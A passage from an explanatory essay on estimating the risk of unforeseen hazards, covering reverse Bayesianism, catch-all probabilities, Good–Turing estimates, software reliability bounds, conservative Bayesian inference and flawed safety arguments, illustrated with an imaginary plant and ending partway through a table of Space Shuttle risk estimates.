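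When the catch-all is counted this way, discovering a new hazard can't raise the estimate of the plant's total risk. Suppose the pump chain has a probability of 2.5 in 100,000 a year. Since it accounts for half of the risk, the total is 5 in 100,000, and it stays there however the engineer divides the catch-all. If only the named hazards must keep their ratio, the total can rise. In the last column, the same pump chain accounts for two fifths of the risk, so the total is 6.25. If the engineer had cut the pumps' share to one fifth and the pipe's to one tenth, the total would have been 12.5, above the plant's limit of 10. The rule permits both divisions, so she can't use it to determine whether the plant is still under its limit.

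Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events. They reply that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar gap, because it specifies how to revise initial probabilities but not what they should be. That is a fair defence of a theory of consistent belief, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because her figure for the pumps came from years of records and she has no records of bursting tanks.

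To fill the gap, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add the assumption that the results of different actions are statistically independent. This is plausible for groundwater pollution from fracking and fires from importing liquefied gas, but implausible for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is. Under this assumption, a person who discovers that a familiar action can have a further result needs only the probability of that result, *δ*, to revise her other probabilities. She multiplies each old probability by 1 − *δ* and divides *δ* among the new possibilities in proportion to the old probabilities they correspond to. But the theory doesn't provide a way to work out *δ*. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the person learns it along with the discovery, and the engineer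 has not learned it.

A discovery can also eliminate old possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020), a later paper that generalises the rule, describes an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing again within a month. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive. This adds a new possible outcome, never competing again, and rules out competing within a month if he takes the drug. In this version of the theory, only the possibilities that remain after the discovery keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

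### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios between the probabilities of surviving possibilities should sometimes change, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for him. This suggestion should lower the probability he gives to an affair relative to mere friendship, but under the rule that ratio must stay the same.

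That case is an expansion, but refinement can have the same effect. Steele and Stefánsson's example is a filmgoer who expects a foreign film and wonders whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. She already knew that the cinema's owner likes simple things, but she had not connected this with the kind of film being shown. Because she associates simple language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely.

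Similar cases are common in risk assessment. Suppose the plant's analysts treated the two pumps' failures as unrelated, then realised that a flood could disable both. According to local records, such a flood happens about once in 5,000 years. If the operators still fail to restore cooling one time in four, floods add 5 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a release through the pump chain, raising it from 2.5 to 7.5 in 100,000. The probability for the corroded pipe stays at 1.25 in 100,000, so the pumps go from being twice as likely as the pipe to cause a release to six times as likely. An analyst who kept the old ratio would have to ignore the flood or raise the pipe's figure without reason.

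*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) raises a further problem, using an example that Steele and Stefánsson quote. A player knows that a British ten-pence coin is fair and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives probability 1/2 to heads, 1/2 to tails and 1/2 to "the lion lands face up". Then she learns that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. She should keep heads and tails at 1/2 each and lower her probability for the lion. But she previously considered heads, tails and the lion equally likely. If those ratios must stay the same, the lion remains as likely as tails, and Stonehenge gets a probability of zero. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. In her view, the right results depend on attitudes that people are already disposed to have toward possibilities they haven't considered.

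The rule's defenders argue that caution requires a person to change only the beliefs that her discovery affects. Steele and Stefánsson quote two versions of this argument, both from philosophers. Wenmackers and Romeijn hold that the new probabilities must stay consistent with the old ones on the parts of the model that existed before. Richard Bradley holds that if a person assumes one of the old possibilities is true, her new probabilities under that assumption should equal her old ones. Steele and Stefánsson accept that such arguments may work in the settings they were made for, such as a list of rival scientific theories that exclude one another. But they object to a general rule, because no clear line separates the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it doesn't.

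Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises her view of what is possible, and only then extends her probabilities to that revised view. In the coin example, the player would presumably first recognise that "tails" and "the lion" are different outcomes, and then ask which of her old probabilities to carry over. Steele and Stefánsson consider a different two-stage defence, in which the discovery leaves every ratio unchanged and a separate act of learning then changes some of them. They reject it as artificial because the person has nothing new to learn from at the second stage. The choice between these accounts makes little difference for the plant, because on any of them the analysts should end up with a higher figure for the pumps and would need the flood records to calculate it.

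Schipper shows that slight doubt about one's own probabilities can also change the ratios. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident that two causes of a fault are equally likely, and gives 1% to the view that the first is twice as likely as the second. She adopts the view she thinks most probable, so she treats the causes as equally likely. She then discovers a distinction that divides each cause in two. The rule doesn't determine how to divide their probabilities, so she considers 100 ways consistent with equal causes and spreads her 99% evenly over them, giving each 0.99%. She considers only one way consistent with the rival view, so it gets the full 1%. That is now the most probable single view, so she adopts it and treats the first cause as twice as likely as the second, even though her confidence in the two original views hasn't changed.

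This result depends on her using only the most likely view. If she had averaged over all the views, she would have given the first cause a probability of about 50.2% both before and after the discovery. Schipper himself says that picking the most likely view adds a non-Bayesian flavour. But risk assessments often rest on a single preferred model, and an analyst who works that way can change her answer just by describing one model in more detail than another.

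### What people do in experiments

Experimenters have tested whether people revise their beliefs in the way Karni and Vierø propose. In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) tested one assumption of the theory, that becoming aware of new possibilities doesn't change a person's taste for risk. Participants chose repeatedly between sure payments and a lottery, in three phases. The first and third phases were the same for everyone, but the second differed across five groups. One group faced an ordinary lottery, and another faced an ambiguous one. A third group knew that there were outcomes they hadn't been told about and knew how many outcomes there were. A fourth knew that outcomes were missing but didn't know the number, and a fifth didn't know that any were missing. Any lasting effect of the second phase on people's taste for risk should appear as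 a difference between their choices in the first and third phases.

Ma and Schipper could not reject the assumption that people's taste for risk stays the same when they discover new possibilities. Schipper later cautioned that the surprises were only extra outcomes in some lotteries, not the kind that transform how a person sees the world. The test is also indirect, because people's taste for risk could stay the same however they revised their probabilities.

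Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, studied the ratios in two preregistered experiments. They compared participants' beliefs about the original events before and after the occurrence of events that participants had not foreseen. When the new situation still contained elements of the old one, Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their model of the old world for a completely different view. An earlier version of the study, *Reverse Bayesianism*, also reported that participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee it.

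These findings fit the philosophers' examples fairly well. People keep the ratios between their old probabilities when a surprise looks like an addition to a familiar world, and drop them when it suggests that they had misunderstood the world. The finding about expectations is more worrying for hazard lists, because it suggests that people who have not yet been surprised assign little or no probability to a catch-all for possibilities they have not thought of.

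### Thinking about "everything else"

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense. Their objective catch-all stands for all the ways the world might be that are inconsistent with those a person has considered. To define it, she would have to subtract the possibilities on her list from the complete set. But she can't grasp the complete set, because it includes possibilities she can't describe. An onlooker who knows more could add a catch-all to a model of her beliefs, but that would describe the onlooker's view of her, not her own view.

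De Canson rejects the charge that catch-alls are defective. According to Steele and Stefánsson, de Canson has also argued that a rational person would always give some probability to the possibility that her list is missing something. Steele and Stefánsson accept that a vague proposition can be usable. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can judge how likely "some unusual road incident" is without considering specific incidents such as collisions and magpie attacks. Steele and Stefánsson therefore allow a subjective catch-all, which stands for a broad class of possibilities that a person suspects she has left out and may be able to describe later. Someone who doesn't suspect that she has left anything out has no subjective catch-all.

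The plant's *u* is much closer to a subjective catch-all than to an objective one, because a referee with a sealed copy of the list could settle a bet on it without having to imagine every way the world might be. The objection is stronger when the harm itself is unknown, as it was with the refrigerants.

### Rejecting an option because of the catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker lists every outcome she can think of, and in each case she would prefer geoengineering to doing without it. She still decides against it because there may be outcomes she hasn't listed.

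Steele and Stefánsson show that a decision-maker can reject geoengineering because of events she hasn't listed and still maximise expected utility, even if she seems to be refusing to weigh the evidence. Suppose she gives the listed events a total probability of 90%, and in those cases geoengineering is better than the alternative by 10 units on her scale of value. She gives the remaining 10% to a catch-all for unlisted events, where she expects geoengineering to be worse by 100 units. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so she rejects geoengineering.

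If she had given the catch-all 8%, the expected gain would have been 9.2 and the expected loss 8, and she would have gone ahead. She refuses only if the catch-all's probability is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Her refusal doesn't reveal that probability, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units would also have led her to refuse. An observer who knows her preferences among the listed events can infer only that probability and harm together are large enough to outweigh the gain. The inference is harder if she suspects that every listed event involves some further detail she doesn't know about, because then no event on the list is free of the unknown.

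Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker could base her judgment of the catch-all (the possibilities she has not foreseen) on experience. If the unforeseen effects of major technologies have mostly harmed nature and society, she has some reason to expect the same of the one she is considering. But she would have to judge the alternative in the same way. A warming planet may also bring surprises, and a policymaker who worries more about those could reach the opposite decision.

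### Anticipating what one will learn

People can't predict which new possibility they will discover, but they can sometimes predict how a discovery will affect their confidence. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for such cases, Awareness Reflection. If the only change a person expects is that her awareness will grow, her probability for a claim now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

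P(*A*) = P(future 1) × P₁(*A*) + P(future 2) × P₂(*A*) + …

Here P₁(*A*) is the probability she would give *A* in the first possible future, and so on. Suppose the engineer puts *u* at 5 in 100,000 and is about to commission an outside review of the hazard list. She thinks the review is equally likely to leave her with a figure of 2 or of 20 for releases from causes that are not on today's list. By this principle, she should now use the average, 11. The listed scenarios total 4 and the plant's limit is 10, so the plant is under the limit with *u* at 5 (a total of 9) and over it with *u* at 11 (a total of 15). She has to hold the list fixed at today's version, because otherwise each hazard the reviewers found would move out of *u* and make it appear smaller.

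Awareness Reflection is weaker than reverse Bayesianism. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a woman thinking of going to the beach gives 40% each to sunny and cloudy weather and 20% to some kind of weather she can't name. She expects that identifying it will lead her to give either 60% to sun and 20% to cloud, or the reverse, with equal chance. Her probabilities for sun and cloud still average 40% each across the two outcomes, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, but she is certain that the ratio between them will change.

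Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a version of the sure-loss argument, also known as a Dutch book argument. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the review will leave her with a 20% probability that some unlisted fault will delay the plant's reopening. Asked how likely the delay is if the review does end that way, she now answers 40%. A bookmaker can exploit the difference in three steps:

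1. She pays $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a delay, with her money back if the review doesn't leave her at 20%.
2. She pays $10 for a second ticket, which pays $20 if the review does leave her at 20%.
3. If it does, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for $20, which she now considers a fair price.

If the review ends any other way, she gets her $40 back and loses the $10. If it leaves her probability at 20%, she makes $10 on the second ticket and loses $20 on the first. Either way she is $10 worse off, although she thought each bet was fair when she made it.

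The argument needs her to have definite probabilities for the opinions she might hold after the review. Without them, she has no price for the second ticket, and the bookmaker can't start. She must also expect to reason as well afterward as she does now. Steele and Stefánsson exclude changes caused by mind-altering drugs, or by experiences disruptive enough to transform a person's whole system of beliefs. She doesn't need to be able to say what the reviewers will find, because the bets concern only a delay and her own later opinion of it.

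A person can therefore give a catch-all a probability, use it in decisions and plan for surprises without contradicting herself. But Awareness Reflection, like de Finetti's coherence, doesn't show that the probability is about right. An engineer who puts *u* at 0.1 in 100,000, and expects the review to leave it unchanged on average, satisfies the principle even if every earlier review of a similar plant found unlisted hazards a hundred times as likely.

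## How small a probability the evidence can support

To check *u*, her estimate of the yearly chance of a release from unlisted causes, the engineer at the imaginary plant needs evidence about causes nobody has seen. She could count the surprises in past incidents, count trials without a failure, or compare the calculated risk with how often similar systems have failed. Each method can support probabilities only down to some limit, and the analysis itself could always be wrong.

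### Counting the types seen only once

Suppose the company that owns the plant has a file of 200 safety incidents from all its sites, sorted by cause. Stuck valves account for dozens of them, but 30 causes appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will have a cause that isn't in the file. It divides the number of causes that appear exactly once by the total number of incidents, which gives 30/200, or about 15%.

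This works because an incident removed at random from the file can stand in for the next one, as long as all the incidents come from the same unchanging source and their order therefore doesn't matter. Thirty of the 200 incidents have a cause that appears nowhere else in the file, so the next incident should have a new cause about 30 times in 200.

Suppose cause *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of incidents. The chance that the *n*th incident has cause *i* and that no earlier one did is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of causes that appear exactly once among *n* incidents is *n* times the sum of this quantity over all causes. The number of one-time causes divided by *n* therefore estimates the chance that the *n*th incident has a new cause, even when we don't know how many causes exist or how common each one is.

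Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed, and Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing in *STADS*. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme ran one for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library that many browsers use, and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, so the chance had fallen below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so a crash would have counted as a new species, and the estimate was therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

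A risk estimate requires the chance that a missing type will turn up, which is easier to estimate than the number of missing types. Böhme also used a formula that estimates the total number of paths from the numbers seen once and twice. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the formula implied that about 1,430 were missing. By the end of the week it had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, which implies that fewer than 500 had been missing at 12 hours.

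The engineer could try to estimate *u* from the incident file. Suppose the analysts have listed every cause in the file. If releases followed the same pattern as incidents, 15% of the risk would come from unlisted causes. The listed scenarios add up to 4 in 100,000 a year, so *u* would be 4 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.7 in 100,000. That is far below 6 in 100,000, the most *u* can be if the plant is to meet its limit. But nearly all the incidents in the file are minor, and causes that are rare among small leaks may be common among disasters.

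The estimate also depends on how finely the investigators sort the incidents. If they separate stuck valves by manufacturer, more causes will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If they treat every incident as unique, it will be 100%. Böhme had less trouble with this because software assigned each input to a path by a fixed rule. But the results applied only to inputs the fuzzer could produce, and a hacker might produce others.

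### What a clean record can show

The company has had plenty of incidents but no releases, so it can't sort releases by cause, but it can use their absence to put an upper bound on their probability. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failure, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true probability were higher than 3/*n*, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound.

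After 300 clean trials the bound is 1 in 100, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. Since the plant's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred identical plants would have to run for 300 years without a release to show that they met it. But a clean record has one great advantage over a hazard list, because it counts against every cause of failure present during the trials, including those nobody had thought of.

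Some industries need much smaller probabilities. A common requirement for an airliner system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonably strict. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft probably has many such systems.

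But testing can't show that software meets the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Her probability that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. She would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before she could give even odds that it will last another billion.

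Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is again about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with 10,000. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

One way engineers have tried to get around this problem is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.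 In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted trend lines to six experimental programs and assumed that the trends would continue. Even then, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is for separate teams to write two versions of the program, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If each version failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million. In experiments, the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. Different teams make similar mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the other fail too.

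A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, her probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, that still leaves a 10% chance that the next product will fall short.

Faster testing has helped more. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking software detects every failure. They also objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on how small a failure probability anyone can demonstrate for software. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence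 people can feasibly collect.

### Using a judgment without overstating it

The remaining way to support a very small probability is to start with a strong belief in it. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing starts. She then has to justify that belief to other people.

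This became a practical problem in the early 1990s, when British regulators were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor's shutdown software was allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware shutdown system. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

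At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that if people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is justified, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only as much as she is willing to defend, for example that she is 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst answer. Before any testing, the worst case is that the system fails on exactly 5 in 10,000 demands if she is right, and on every demand if she is wrong:

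0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

This is about 1 in 95, or 21 times the figure she was 99% confident in. Because of her 1% doubt, the result can't be lower than 1 in 100, however small that figure is. To treat 1 in 1,000 as true because she believes 1 in 10,000, she would need to be 99.91% confident in the smaller figure.

The worst case falls quickly with testing, because a system that failed on every demand would fail the first test. After only 50 clean demands, it drops from 0.010495 to 0.000573. Nearly all the support for the smaller number comes from her prior 99% confidence, since without it the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 6%. More clean tests bring the worst case closer to 0.0005, but it can't go lower unless she says how likely lower values are. She could do this by giving some probability to the system having no faults, which Bishop and colleagues think an expert might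 plausibly do for a very simple design.

The word "conservative" also means less here than it seems to. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the caution is relative, since the worst starting belief for one question may not be the worst for another. They also note earlier findings that a small correlation between trials can change the results significantly. Their later paper on self-driving cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), examines safety monitors whose logs record each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that an assessor who uses such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

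### Subtracting the known risk from the total

If the engineer knew how often plants like hers release poison for any reason, she could subtract the listed risk and treat the rest as *u*. Everett and Dezfuli develop this idea for spacecraft in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018). They observe that the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically not fallen below about 1 in 200 launches, so they would doubt that a new design could fail less often than about 1 in 500. If a PRA of a new rocket gives 1 in 1,000, the PRA is probably incomplete.

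Everett and Dezfuli assume that known and unknown causes of failure are independent. The total probability is then the sum of the two minus the chance that both occur, which rearranges to

unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

If a rocket has a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 and a total risk of 1 in 200, the risk from unknown causes would be 0.004, or 1 in 250, which is about four fifths of the total.

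In their example, the known risk is 0.1 and the total risk is 0.3, so the unknown risk is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Because neither input is certain, they then replace each with a distribution. The known risk has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the total has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A simulation gives an unknown risk with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. In the simulation, they assume that the known and unknown risks are high or low together, as they would be if a weak safety programme raised both.

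The PRA result should also affect the estimate of the total risk. Everett and Dezfuli introduce a completeness factor, the share of the total risk that the analysis has captured. They give it a mean of 0.3, which they describe as roughly consistent with NASA guidance for new systems developed under time pressure, such as the shuttle. If the known risk of 0.1 is 30% of the total, the total is about 0.33. Combining this with the earlier estimate of 0.3 gives 0.32, about three times the risk a manager would see by looking only at the PRA.

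This correction depends heavily on the completeness factor. If the analysis had captured 60% of the risk, the same PRA result would imply a total of about 0.17. The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence on how much risk similar analyses have missed. Everett and Dezfuli reply that an ordinary PRA also uses a completeness factor, implicitly set at 100%, the most optimistic value possible.

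Subtraction works best where failures are common enough to count, as they are with rockets. Suppose plants like the engineer's have had three releases in 30,000 plant-years, a rate of 10 in 100,000. With so few events, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 29 in 100,000. Subtracting the listed 4 leaves *u* anywhere from zero to about 25. The bottom of the interval is below the listed total, and a true rate that low would mean the PRA had overestimated the known risk. The engineer can't tell from these figures whether *u* is below 6.

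### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that very small risk estimates face a further limit. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

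P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

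A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies finding that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, although lives depend on simple arithmetic. The model can be wrong as well as the calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The underlying theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

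Ord and colleagues' main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more strangelets. Physicists argued that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the physicists' estimate of the risk.

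The safety case for the collider did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger risk, though nobody could have known that before they did the work.

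The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was black holes. Ord and colleagues calculated how small the formula's second term, P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*), would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for running the collider, the term would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They concluded that nobody had yet argued for such a low figure, and that the safety report should not be treated as final.

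CERN's physicists did not put a probability on disaster in their main black hole analysis. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a figure may follow from the physics if the physics is right. Using it as an estimate of the actual risk would require near certainty that the argument contained no important mistake, or that a mistake would make almost no difference to the risk.

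Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea how likely a catastrophe is given a flaw, but they argue that crude values are enough to show the problem. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the report's estimate of 1 in a billion is roughly right only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is well below 1 in a million. Whoever relies on the report should give a reason to think it is that low.

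This reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't establish that the risk is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were 1 in a million, the total would be only 2 in a billion. Sometimes there is good reason to think that chance is tiny. For example, we don't need a watertight argument that dropping a pencil is safe, because there is no plausible way for it to destroy the world. Ord and colleagues add that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are a harder case because physicists had described specific ways they might cause a disaster.

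A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion and could rise by far more. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the average of 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, weighted 90 to 10, would be about 1 in 10 million.

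A second argument can reduce the chance of error if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed have only a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed. The CERN analysis similarly argued that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, and that any stable ones that did lose it would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

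Conservative Bayesian inference before testing is a special case of the same formula, in which the assessor's claim replaces the argument and the chance of failure is 100% if the claim is wrong. For the imaginary plant, the added risk depends on how good the analysis is. If the chance of a serious flaw were 1 in 1,000 and the yearly risk given a flaw were also 1 in 1,000, the addition would be 0.1 in 100,000, which is small compared with the limit of 10 in 100,000. If the chance of a serious flaw were 10%, with the same yearly risk given a flaw, the addition would be 10 in 100,000, equal to the whole limit.

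### When new hazards are being created

All of these methods treat the past and the future as samples from the same source, so they can fail badly for hazards that didn't exist when people collected the evidence.

A hypothetical company updates its software regularly. Each update introduces one new fault, which causes exactly two incidents before engineers fix it. After 200 incidents, the file contains 100 causes that each appear twice. Because no cause appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident has a new cause is 0/200, or zero. Yet half of the incidents had a new cause when they happened, and the next one certainly will. The estimate is wrong because it ignores the order of the incidents. A simple check is to go through the file by date and count how often a new cause appeared. If the possible causes and their probabilities were fixed, new causes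 should become rarer over time, but here they keep appearing at the same rate.

Subtracting known risk from total risk has a similar problem. In Everett and Dezfuli's example, a known risk of 0.1 and a total of 0.3 gave an unknown risk of 0.22. If a design change adds an unidentified, independent hazard with a probability of 0.1, the true total becomes 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37, and the unknown risk becomes 0.27/0.9, or 0.30. The engineers would keep using 0.22 until the new systems had failed often enough to show the increase.

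Even a sound safety argument can go out of date. Suppose the report in Ord and colleagues' example starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and each year there is a 1% chance that a change makes its argument no longer apply. After ten years, the chance that people are relying on a flawed or outdated argument is nearly 10%. If the yearly risk when the argument fails is still 1 in 1,000, the total yearly risk has risen from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

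A clean record can keep misleading people after a system changes. Suppose a system passes 30,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its risk of failure, and an update then adds a fault that makes it fail once in 1,000 trials. The true risk is now at least ten times the bound. But the next 100 trials have a 90% chance of all being clean, and people who don't know about the fault will take them as further evidence of safety. The testers could restart the count after each update, but if updates come every 1,000 trials, the bound will never fall below 3 in 1,000.

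Discarding old evidence after a change in conditions is wasteful if the change was small. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give old evidence partial credit. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in a city in winter without failures, and an assessor wants to know whether it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer. She is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, her worst-case confidence that the car meets this target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds almost nothing, because it can't remove her doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

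Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base the 90% on the share of driving made up of adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. But someone had to decide which scenarios count as adverse. If summer driving has a danger that nobody has thought of, the 9% won't include it, and the comparison will make summer look safer than it is.

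## How much past risk assessments left out

Everett and Dezfuli's correction depends on a completeness factor, the share of the total risk that an analysis has captured. The engineer can't measure that share at her plant, which has never had a release, but she can look at older systems with enough operating history to compare the calculated risk with what happened. Let *m* be the ratio of omitted risk to known risk, where omitted risk includes unlisted hazards and underappreciated ones. Her known risk is 4 in 100,000 a year and her limit is 10 in 100,000, so the plant meets the limit only if *m* is below 1.5.

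### Thirty years of Space Shuttle estimates

In a NASA-funded study, Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this ratio for the Space Shuttle, other rockets and nuclear reactors. For the Shuttle, they collected 28 years of analysts' estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight.

| Year | Chance of losing the crew | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgment |
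| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Similar approach with more use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house PRA, with a limited scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Unpublished analysis, similar to the 1995 one |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full-scope PRAs after the *Columbia* accident |

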